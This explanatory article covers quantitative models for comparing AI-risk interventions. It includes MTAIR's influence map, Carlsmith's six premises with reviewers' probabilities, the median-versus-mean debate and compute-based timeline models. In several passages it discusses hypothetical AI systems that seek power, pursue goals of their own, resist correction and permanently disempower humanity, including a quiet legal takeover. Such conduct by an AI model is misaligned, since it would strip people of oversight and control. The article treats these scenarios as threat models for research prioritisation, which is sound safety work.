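# Quantitative Models of AI Risk for Comparing Interventions

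## What these models calculate

Quantitative models of AI risk estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and how much a particular action would change that likelihood. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future prospects. The action, which modellers call an intervention, could be, for example, a research grant, a law, or a company's promise to hold back a new system. The models suit people who have to choose between interventions on a limited budget.

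Without a model, people tend to argue over such choices without making progress. Someone who expects very powerful AI within two years will favour emergency measures, while someone who expects it in twenty will favour patient research, and both can be reasoning well from their assumptions. Once they have written those assumptions down as numbers, they can check whether their disagreement about dates explains why they favour different approaches.

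An integrated model combines several parts of the question in one calculation. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), for instance, connects debates about how machines might reach high-level intelligence with debates about safety research and loss of control. Narrower models follow a single route to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which the modeller picks one plausible pathway, such as criminals using AI in a cyberattack, breaks it into measurable steps and assigns a number to each. The resulting model suits questions about cyberattacks, but a funder can't use it to judge whether the money would do more good in another field unless somebody has built a comparable model for that field.

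### The inputs

An integrated model needs a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability. It also needs a takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI moves from that level to a much higher one. People have time to notice problems and respond if takeoff lasts ten years, but they need to finish most of the safety work beforehand if it lasts three months. Alignment difficulty is how much work or time it takes to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

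The remaining inputs are how much the intervention lowers the risk in each kind of world and how much it costs. The effect on risk is probably the hardest input to estimate. Nobody has observed a grant preventing an AI catastrophe, so modellers have to rely on judgement or further assumptions.

Because the effect is a difference, it also depends on the baseline, which is the outcome the model predicts without the intervention. The baseline can include what others would do. If a second foundation would have paid for the same research anyway, most of the benefit is already in the baseline and the first foundation's grant adds little.

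### The core formula

The modeller divides the future into scenarios, each one a combination of the uncertain inputs. For every scenario *s* there is a probability P(*s*), a risk of catastrophe in the baseline R₀(*s*), and a risk with the intervention in place R₁(*s*). Then:

Benefit = Σ P(*s*) × [R₀(*s*) − R₁(*s*)]

These models multiply the fall in risk in each scenario by the probability of that scenario, then add up the results. They divide the total by the intervention's cost to get the risk reduction per dollar, so that cheap and expensive interventions can be compared.

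The scenarios describe the world as it would be *without* the intervention. If a law would delay AI by a year, the modeller keeps the probabilities of "short timeline" and "long timeline" the same and includes the law's effect in R₁. Changing both would count the delay twice. Interventions can backfire, in which case the fall in risk is negative.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A funder can pay for either an alignment research programme or a campaign for a policy that would delay advanced AI, and both cost the same. The timeline is either short or long, alignment is either hard or easy, and the funder considers all four combinations equally likely. The last two columns show the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points.

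| Scenario | Probability | Alignment research | Delay policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, hard alignment | 25% | 1 | 5 |
| Short timeline, easy alignment | 25% | 2 | 1 |
| Long timeline, hard alignment | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| Long timeline, easy alignment | 25% | 2 | 0 |

The entries are based on the idea that research on a hard problem takes years to produce results, so it achieves most when timelines are long, while delay is most valuable when AI is close and nobody knows how to make it safe.

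The sum for research is (0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.25 × 2) = 2.25 points. The sum for delay is (0.25 × 5) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 0) = 1.75 points. Research has the higher total, and it also gives more points per dollar until its cost is about 29% higher than the delay campaign's.

Now suppose the funder reads new forecasts and raises the probability of a short timeline to 80%, leaving hard and easy alignment equally likely. The two short-timeline scenarios then have a probability of 40% each, and the two long-timeline scenarios 10% each. Research falls to 1.8 points and delay rises to 2.5. This reverses their ranking, although the entries in the last two columns have not changed.

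The better option depends on the chance of a short timeline, *p*. Research averages 1.5 points in the short scenarios and 3 in the long ones, so its expected benefit is 3 − 1.5*p*. Delay averages 3 points in the short scenarios and 0.5 in the long ones, so its expected benefit is 0.5 + 2.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.625, so the funder should pay for research if the chance of a short timeline is below 62.5% and for delay if it is above.

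Two funders who disagree only on whether *p* is 55% or 70% should therefore spend their money differently, and a gap of that size is ordinary in this field. Even one group's view can move further than that within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in November that all the forecasters at their organisation, the AI Futures Project, now expected AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

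### Parameters, structure and uncertainty

The quantity *p* and the eight entries in the last two columns are parameters, numbers the user can change while keeping the rest of the model the same. Changing parameters to see which ones alter the conclusion is called sensitivity analysis. Finding the break-even value of *p* was a simple example. The same method works for alignment difficulty: with the timeline back at even odds, delay overtakes research once the chance of hard alignment passes 75%. It also works for a single entry. Research's score in the long, hard scenario would have to drop from 4 points to 2 for the two options to tie. A funder can use these results to decide which estimate to spend more time on.

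A structural assumption is a choice about the model's form, so changing a parameter's value does not alter it. The example assumes that the two interventions work separately, so a funder who bought both would get 2.25 + 1.75 = 4 points. But delay might give research more time. If delay raised the value of research in the short, hard scenario from the table's 1 point to the 4 points it would be worth on a long timeline, buying both would yield 4.75 points, which would strengthen the case for splitting the money. The original model omits this interaction, and adjusting *p* cannot add it. The model also treats timeline and difficulty as unrelated, and a link between them could change the ranking by itself.

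Structural choices are easy to overlook because they are not among the numbers a user can adjust. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that in 2023 released a model comparing projects on existential risk, global health and animal welfare, warns that its model does not represent uncertainty about these choices. If the modeller has left out something important, the range of results will be too narrow. That is a reason to distrust the error bars, though perhaps not to give up on models. In a review published by the research group Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub defends writing down explicit functional forms, saying they provide "a starting point to argue about".

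Four scenarios are easy to add up by hand, but real models have many more inputs, most of which can take any value in a range, so nobody can list all the combinations. Monte Carlo simulation samples them instead. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its distribution, runs the calculation, stores the result and repeats the process with fresh draws. After thousands of runs, the stored results form a distribution.

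Suppose the funder in the example is unsure of *p* and considers every value between 30% and 90% equally plausible. Over many runs, research still averages slightly more than delay, 2.1 points to 2.0, but delay scores higher in about 46% of the runs. The averages alone would not show how close the decision was.

Rethink Priorities' model draws 150,000 samples from each input's distribution. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, the model makes it fail completely in about 30% of the runs instead of reducing every result by 30%. Both methods give the same average, but simulating failure also shows the user how often the money achieves nothing. These simulations don't correct bad inputs, and Rethink Priorities concedes that where people are truly ignorant, they may just be replacing their ignorance with a somewhat arbitrary distribution.

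### The example of climate economics

Climate economists have built models of this general kind since around 1990, and some of the AI work borrows from them openly. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) defines an integrated assessment model as one that combines knowledge from two or more domains in a single framework. Its model, DICE, links economics to climate science in a loop. Economic output causes emissions, emissions raise the concentration of carbon in the air, carbon raises the temperature, and warming destroys a share of output. Society can give up some consumption now to cut emissions, and the program searches for the path that makes people best off over time.

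Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), whose full title includes the term "integrated assessment model", has a similar loop, in which investment in AI automates work, automation raises output, and part of the output goes back into AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) builds AI investment into DICE itself.

Climate models are useful to AI modellers partly as examples of good modelling practice. Barrage and Nordhaus explicitly define their baseline as including existing climate policies but not those that governments have only announced, and they distinguish it from a world with no climate policies. An AI model similarly needs to specify whether its baseline includes voluntary company commitments.

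Results in climate economics can also depend heavily on a model's structure. In DICE, the damage from warming grows with the square of the temperature increase, which gives a loss of about 3% of output at 3 °C and 12.5% at 6 °C. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) describes an extra term, proposed by the economist Martin Weitzman, under which 6 °C would destroy half of output. It also describes a version of DICE with five climate tipping points that can trigger one another. Adding them raised the initial social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more unit of emissions, nearly eightfold.

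Barrage and Nordhaus warn that they calibrated their damage equation on estimates for 1 to 4 °C of warming and that evidence beyond that range is thin. The corresponding step in an AI model, from a very capable system to a catastrophe, has even less support because there are no past cases to calibrate it on.

### Four kinds of output

Few of the models in use report the quantity in the core formula directly. They stop at different points along the way.

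Some models calculate the probability of a catastrophe. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, a working model that the MTAIR team published in 2023, multiplies six estimates to get the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a period the user has in mind. The result is a baseline, so to value an intervention, the user has to decide which of the six estimates it would change and by how much, then run the model again.

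Other models estimate how long an intervention would delay a milestone in AI development. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that if companies could use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress,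 would come a year later. Because the milestones differ, a reader has to check which one each estimate refers to before comparing the delays.

Epoch AI's GATE model projects economic growth at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. Epoch AI describes such results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the model's structure and parameter values are correct. GATE's three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy. None of them calculates a risk of catastrophe, and faster growth could accompany either higher or lower risk.

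Funders' tools, which estimate risk reduced per dollar, come closest to the core formula, but their units vary. Rethink Priorities converts everything into years of healthy life saved per $1,000, so that work on existential risk can be compared with malaria nets. This conversion requires assumptions about how many people will live in the future, which an estimate of risk reduction alone does not.

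Converting one kind of output into another always requires an extra assumption, often a contentious one. In the invented example, the same delay policy reduced risk by 5 points in one scenario and not at all in another. A model that reported only "six months' delay" would show the same result in both. To compare that delay with a research grant, someone has to estimate how much each month of delay reduces risk and how much it costs to bring the delay about.

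## Mapping the risk argument and putting probabilities on it

Putting probabilities on an argument about AI risk requires knowing which claims it contains and how they depend on one another. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project began by mapping these claims and their dependencies, and its team published a large map of the debate in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, some of its members worked with the makers of their modelling software to release a much smaller, quantitative model based on a single argument for concern.

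### The map of the debate

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew an informal diagram of the main disagreements in AI alignment, showing which beliefs affect others. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project aimed to add newer research and more of the disputed hypotheses, and to move the diagram into software that could also hold numbers. Manheim (2021) introduced the first version as a series of posts in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed a year later.

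The team used Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams, in which arrows connect nodes that each stand for a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change the estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. Small square nodes combine hypotheses with AND, OR or NOT, and some nodes open into their own diagrams. According to *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study by Analytica's makers, blue nodes stand for disputed hypotheses, green ones for research agendas and red ones for catastrophes.

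The arrows never form a loop, so a calculation can run from one side of the map to the other. It would start with modules on computer hardware, neuroscience, progress in AI and analogies such as human evolution. These feed an estimate of when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. The next modules cover takeoff speed and "mesa-optimisation", in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own instead of the one its developers rewarded. After those come modules on the effects of safety research and then on the catastrophes themselves.

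Someone who doubts an early step in the risk argument can have reason to doubt many of the later ones. For example, people dispute whether very capable machines will act as agents with goals. If the machines do, they are more likely to improve themselves or design their own successors. If that proves feasible, takeoff could be very fast, and developers would have less time to notice and correct bad behaviour.

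*Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence* covers the red end of the map. There, misaligned machine intelligence appears only if somebody builds high-level machine intelligence, nobody finds a way to align it beforehand, and its developers can't correct it as they go. The map then splits into two branches. In one, a single project or coalition gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome all opposition, and uses it with catastrophic results. In the other, nobody dominates, but either people lose control to many AI systems, gradually or when many fail together, or competition between human groups destroys most of what they value.

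Most of these links are described in words, but a few are close to arithmetic. One module tests whether a leading AI project could outgrow everyone else without any fighting, by comparing the time it would need to reach half of world output with its lead over its rivals. In an invented example, a project starts with 1% of world output and doubles its own output every three months while the rest of the economy stands still. It must grow 99-fold to match the rest of the world's output. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about 20 months, so a two-year lead would be enough but a one-year lead would not. The team treated half of world output as an upper limit on the advantage needed, since political leaders have taken over countries while controlling far less.

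The green modules matter most to a funder because a grant would enter the calculation there. The team worked through one agenda at some length, iterated distillation and amplification, which proposes to train strong AI systems under the supervision of people assisted by weaker ones. In the map, the agenda succeeds only if the research finishes before high-level machine intelligence arrives, the resulting systems can compete with unaligned ones on cost and ability, and the training objective is itself safe. Investment affects when the research finishes. The structure is sensible for estimating what a grant is worth, but the team described this part as a loose model of a few aspects and left out many other agendas. It was also unsure how to estimate research timelines or value partial success.

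### What the team planned and what it finished

The plan was to ask experts whether the structure was right, collect their probability distributions for the nodes, and run Monte Carlo simulations to estimate the probability of each catastrophe. A user could then change an input, such as the investment in one research agenda, and see how much the probabilities changed. This would have given funders the comparison they need between the risk with an intervention and the baseline risk.

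The team delivered the map in software that could accept probabilities, but without the expert values to go in it. One obstacle was that experts did not share a vocabulary. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* points out that asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is unhelpful if respondents understand the term differently or reject it. The team therefore borrowed pile sorting from anthropology. An expert receives cards with terms from the debate, groups them in whatever way seems useful and talks through the choices, while an interviewer asks what the terms mean and why some belong together. When the paper was written, the team had tested the method only internally and had not worked out how to summarise the results except in long qualitative discussions.

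A map without numbers has some value as a checklist, and *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* recommends it to people who write AI scenarios, but it can't be used to rank two grants. Analytica described a second phase that would put numbers on selected forecasts and risks and on "the effects of interventions", but the model released in 2023 covered only the risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

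*A model based approach to AI existential risk* replaced the map's many modules with a single argument, taken from Carlsmith (2021). That report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, was written for the foundation Open Philanthropy and ends with six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises hold.

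| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
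| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two lowest probabilities, for premises 3 and 5, are much of the reason the overall risk estimate is not higher. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected a perfectly aligned system to be very hard to build, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, with people limiting its abilities and monitoring it. On premise 5, a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the loss of all human control, and governments and companies might respond before that point.

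Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Using low or high values for every premise moved the result between about 1% and 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. By May 2022 it had risen above 10%. The product of the six probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

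Adding steps to an argument also tends to lower the final probability, because people are reluctant to give any single claim a very high probability. Someone who gives each of six premises 90% ends up at 53%, and may not have meant to express that much doubt. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he chose both sets of numbers and was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

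Later users of the 2023 model also found problems with the premises themselves. Participants at a workshop on the model pointed out that premise 3 can be true in a world that also contains some well-aligned systems, which might help defend against the others. Anyone estimating premises 4 and 5 then has to average over worlds with and without such defenders, with fast and slow takeoffs, and with and without a response to early accidents. The trillion-dollar threshold also fitted badly with a quiet takeover, in which AI systems gain influence legally and cause no visible damage.

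### How far the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The twelve public reviews contain overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Five of these reviews show why the estimates differ.

| Reviewer | Premise 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
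| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree on whether the systems will be possible by 2070, but they differ by a factor of 750 on whether aligned systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. Kokotajlo's overall figure is higher than the 44% obtained by multiplying the six answers. Reviewers' overall estimates did not have to follow from the premises, and Kokotajlo was one of the reviewers who worried about multi-step arguments.

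*A model based approach to AI existential risk* gives the median among the reviewers as 9.15%, but the median of their twelve overall estimates is about 3%. The higher figure probably comes from multiplying the median answers to each question. The two procedures give different results because the reviewer in the middle on one premise is usually not in the middle on the next. A "median expert" figure for a chain of probabilities could come from either procedure, so it helps to check which one was used.

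### Turning disagreement into a distribution

The MTAIR team doubted that an average of such scattered opinions would be credible, so it replaced each probability with a distribution over probabilities to show the spread of opinion. The team called this meta-uncertainty. In 2021 it had used the word more broadly, for anything that should lower confidence in the whole model, such as the poor record of long-range forecasting.

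The model converts each probability *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value. A bell curve over the probabilities themselves would extend below 0% and above 100%. On the log-odds scale, the model draws a bell curve around a chosen median, with the same variance as the reviewers' answers, then converts it back to probabilities. The result is called a logit-normal distribution. With a median of 40% and a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds, for instance, about two-thirds of the distribution lies between 13% and 75%.

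The model then runs a Monte Carlo simulation on the six distributions. With the distributions centred on the reviewers' median answers and reflecting the spread around them, the risk of catastrophe is below 1% in half of the runs, above 17% in about 10% of them, and above 27% in about 5%.

The fitted curve looks too optimistic compared with the reviews, in which three of the twelve reviewers gave an overall risk above 27%. Twelve people are a small sample, but the model would also produce such a gap because it draws each premise independently. A single run can combine Kokotajlo's view of premise 3 with something like Thorstad's view of premise 5, whereas reviewers who worry about one step tend to worry about the others.

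In the model, the team also tries to allow for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong in a way that none of its steps reveals. Carlsmith's decomposition is an "inside view", which follows a chain of causes. An "outside view" is based on how a class of similar cases turned out. The team discusses five such classes, which support different conclusions. New species have often displaced established ones, which is a reason for concern if AI amounts to a new species. But predictions of catastrophe have often failed, perhaps because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once warned. The other three classes are claims that the present century is uniquely important, the work of professional futurists, and past forecasts about transformative technologies.

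The user scores the outside-view arguments between 0 and 1 and decides how much weight to give them against Carlsmith's. In a simple weighted average, an inside view of 5.1% with three times the weight of an outside view of 1% gives about 4.1%. Equal weights, which the workshop participants preferred, give about 3%. No data can settle the right weight, but choosing one is still useful because it expresses a general distrust of such arguments as a number that other people can question.

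### Why the median falls and the mean does not

The most surprising result came when the team kept Carlsmith's six probabilities at the centre and steadily widened the distributions around them. With no uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, the risk of catastrophe was 5%. As the distributions widened, the median fell to about 0.75% but the mean barely changed, so whether greater uncertainty seemed to lower the risk depended on which average the user looked at.

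A case with two factors shows what is going on. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with both values equally likely and the two factors independent. There are four equally likely combinations:

| First factor | Second factor | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

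The mean is 0.25, the product of the two averages (0.5 × 0.5), but the median is 0.09. One low factor makes the product low, and a high factor can't make up for it, because multiplying by even 0.9 makes a number smaller. Most combinations are therefore below the mean, and the few in which every factor is high are far above it. The effect is stronger with six factors.

The mean stays put because of a standard identity:

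E[*xy*] = E[*x*] × E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two factors rise and fall together. It is zero when they are independent, as the 2023 model assumes, so widening the distributions can't change the mean of the product unless it changes the means of the factors. It does change them slightly in the model, because the software keeps each factor's median fixed. As a logit-normal distribution widens around a fixed median, its mean moves towards 50%. The means fall for the four of Carlsmith's six probabilities that are above 50% and rise for the two at 40%, which slightly lowers the mean of the product. When the team kept the means fixed instead, this effect disappeared.

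Someone who wants to minimise expected harm needs the mean risk rather than the median. Suppose 100 societies face the risks in the table. The risk is 1% in 25 of them, 9% in 50 and 81% in 25, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.25 + 4.5 + 20.25 = 25. A planner who used the median would expect only nine. A safeguard that eliminated the risk and cost 15% of the loss from a catastrophe would be worth buying, because the mean risk is 25%, but a planner who used the median of 9% would reject it.

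### The argument for "dissolving" AI risk

This dispute began with Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which also appeared on a forum under the pen name Froolow. In it, Bates argued that people who multiply their best guesses systematically overestimate the danger. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that had offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI.

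Bates surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. Fourteen of the respondents considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey left out the 2070 deadline and treated the deliberate use of AI to destroy humanity as a separate case. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, making each one by picking a random respondent's answer for each premise and multiplying the answers. The headline figure for the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 1.6%. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulated forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

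The method came from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected another civilisation when the galaxy seems as if it should contain many. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed that the puzzle largely disappears once researchers account for their uncertainty about each factor. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contained a million other civilisations or none, the expected number would be 500,000, but there would still be a 50% chance of none.

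*A model based approach to AI existential risk* argues that this reasoning holds for aliens but not for AI. The Fermi question is how likely it is that the number of civilisations is below one, and extra uncertainty raises that probability by putting more of the distribution at the low end. The AI question is how likely a catastrophe is, all things considered. That probability is the mean over the possible risk levels, which extra uncertainty does not change. The paper concludes that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion.

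They are right about the headline figure of 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of odds. This method averages the log odds of all the forecasts and converts the result back to a probability, so very small probabilities lower it sharply. In the two-factor case it gives about 12.5%, even though the catastrophe happens 25% of the time, and a person who bet at odds based on 12.5% would lose money. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulated forecasts was about 9.6%.

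Even that figure is probably too low as a summary of what the respondents believed. Multiplying each person's own answers together gives a mean of about 17.3%. Mixing different people's answers removed the tendency of optimists to be optimistic throughout, which is the covariance term in the identity above. In the two-factor case, if both factors are always high together or low together, the risk is either 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. Some of the correlation between a person's answers may only reflect temperament, which would be some reason to remove it. But much of it could reflect a coherent view of how AI will develop, in which case independent draws discard real information.

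Bates also argued that funders should spend more on finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk, and prepare different strategies for each. The reply doesn't undermine this point. For example, the safeguard discussed earlier costs 15% of the loss. Buying it in every case saves 25 points of expected loss, for a net gain of 10 points. A funder who could first learn the true values of both factors would buy it only where the risk is 81%, for an expected gain of 0.25 × (81 − 15) = 16.5 points. The information is therefore worth 6.5 points, which can't be calculated from the mean risk alone.

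A wide distribution is a reason to look for evidence only when research could narrow it. MTAIR stresses that its inputs are degrees of belief, not estimates of a quantity that exists in the world, but it also says that meta-uncertainty indicates how far new evidence would shift a person's beliefs. If the spread only records that 42 people guessed differently, collecting more guesses won't help much.

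### Does catastrophe or survival need many things to go right?

The fall in the median also depends on the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires every premise to hold. Suppose instead that catastrophe happens unless two safeguards both hold, and that each has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 of holding, as before. The risk is then one minus the product of their probabilities, which is 0.99, 0.91, 0.91 or 0.19, with a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.91. Uncertainty raises the median in this case, so someone who relied on medians would conclude that being less certain about the safeguards makes catastrophe more likely.

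Rewording an argument can't have this effect. "All six premises hold" and "none of the six fails" describe the same event, and when Carlsmith restated the premises positively, the chance of avoiding catastrophe came out at about 95%, as it should. The two small models differ in substance, because a single success is enough to save everyone in one, while a single failure is enough to doom everyone in the other. Their means therefore differ too, and averaging more carefully won't remove the difference.

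The case for Carlsmith's structure is that people could stop the process at many points. Developers test systems before releasing them and have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident. If weaker systems misbehave first, companies can recall products, legislators can pass laws and governments can make agreements that would have seemed impossible earlier. Carlsmith noted that nuclear weapons had spread less by 2021 than a forecaster in 1950 would probably have expected. Humanity survived earlier dangers without first guaranteeing its safety, and often without much of a plan. A model in which survival requires a fixed list of achievements leaves out the possibility of surviving this way.

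Nate Soares, one of the twelve reviewers, argued for the opposite structure, in which many organisations will be able to build dangerous systems and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing it, the combined risk is 40%, and stopping one developer leaves the other nine. In his view, lasting safety requires somebody to build an aligned system and then use it to end the danger from everyone else, and both steps have to succeed. Soares also expected little help from warnings, because the range of ability in which an AI system can do enormous damage and still be stopped might be narrow, and institutions might respond badly even to a clear accident. The world could therefore fail at alignment even if the problem isn't especially hard.

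Soares assigned 85% to the systems becoming possible, 95% to alignment being difficult and 95% to catastrophe once the systems are deployed, which multiply to 77%. So Carlsmith's format can express the pessimistic view, provided the later steps get probabilities close to one. The disagreement is about whether those steps are separate chances to avoid catastrophe. They are if takeoff is slow and people learn from failures elsewhere. If takeoff is fast, or the same incompetence causes every failure, the steps are effectively one, and listing them separately encourages too much optimism.

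The time limit also matters, because Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070, and avoiding catastrophe until a given date is easier than ending the danger for good. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, complained that the report's framing leads people to focus on the easier goal and to underrate the problem of many developers.

Participants in the MTAIR workshop thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but advised against simply switching to one that leans the other way. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* suggests building a second model, in which success requires several achievements, and comparing the two. The 2023 release contains only Carlsmith's model. In this respect it is a step back from the 2021 map, whose separate branches could represent several routes to catastrophe at once.

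### Interventions and later surveys of experts

Neither phase of MTAIR compared interventions. The map included a node for research funding but had no expert values. The 2023 model did include values, but users could not enter a grant or a policy. Carlsmith had explicitly set aside the questions of which interventions are available and how they compare.

A user could still try it by hand with the reviewers' numbers. Suppose one programme lowers the probability of premise 3 by four percentage points, by making alignment easier, and another lowers the probability of premise 5 by four points, by improving the response to an AI system that is already causing damage. With Garfinkel's numbers, the first programme removes 27% of the risk and the second 13%. With Aschenbrenner's, the first removes 10% and the second 20%. The two reviewers would therefore rank the programmes in opposite orders, even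 though their estimates of the total risk are close, at 0.4% and 0.5%. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, a cut of a given number of points removes the most risk when it applies to the premise with the lowest probability. A real programme might not lower every reviewer's estimate by the same number of points, and MTAIR collected no evidence on whether it would.

The choice of structure also affects the value of interventions. A pessimist who thinks catastrophe requires two failures, each 90% likely, puts the risk at 81%. Cutting the probability of one failure to 70% lowers the risk by 18 points, to 63%. If survival instead requires two safeguards that each have a 10% chance of holding, raising one of those chances to 30% lowers the risk only from 99% to 97%. A funder who shares Soares's view should be wary of programmes that fix one problem and leave the rest, even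 when that problem is serious.

Building such models by hand is laborious. AMTAIR, a thesis project that tries to automatically extract risk models from written arguments, credits MTAIR in its *Preface* with showing that formal modelling was possible, "even if arduously manual". Automation could produce more maps, but somebody would still have to supply the probabilities.

Some projects have since collected expert estimates, mostly for narrower risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes work with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Much of the institute's later work concerns biological and cyber risks, where it finds that the estimates of domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) tend to be relatively close. In 2026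 Krys defended a quantitative risk project that had held workshops to get expert values for a detailed model. The experts favoured narrow questions, and the model combined their answers into an estimate of annual risk. One critic thought it would be better to ask cybersecurity experts for the final figure directly, particularly when they know more about an AI system than its test scores.

Asking the same people both kinds of question would be a fair way to compare the methods. In Bates's survey, respondents' direct estimates roughly matched the product of their separate answers, while Kokotajlo's direct estimate was about 20 percentage points higher than the product. Agreement between the two shows only that people are consistent. Checking their accuracy requires outcomes, and forecasts of annual cyberattack losses can be checked much sooner than Carlsmith's premises about 2070.

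## Modelling when advanced AI arrives and how fast it improves

Carlsmith's estimate of a 65% chance that powerful AI would be possible by 2070 does not distinguish between 2028 and 2068. Models of timelines and takeoff speed are meant to be more precise. They start from quantities that people can at least partly measure, such as the growth of companies' computing power (compute).

### Compute needed and compute affordable

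In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain and when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI later built a similar model with four components: investment in training, the price-performance of hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute required. Investment multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys gives physical compute. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so the model multiplies physical compute by software efficiency. The product is effective compute, the amount developers would have needed for the same result with the algorithms of a fixed starting year.

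Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run today uses 10²⁶ operations and that advanced AI would need 10³² with today's algorithms. Each year, spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and algorithms become twice as efficient. Effective compute then grows 5.6-fold a year and closes the millionfold gap in eight years. If the requirement is a thousand times higher, closing the gap takes only four more years. If spending stops growing, closing the original gap takes more than 13 years. Basing the requirement on a rough guess about the brain therefore distorts the forecast less than one might expect, provided the growth rates are right.

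Cotra's model leaves out the effect of AI on AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds it by splitting research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over. The user sets the effective compute at which AI can do 20% of the tasks and the larger amount at which it can do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, software efficiency rises faster, and effective compute sooner reaches the level at which AI can do even more of the tasks.

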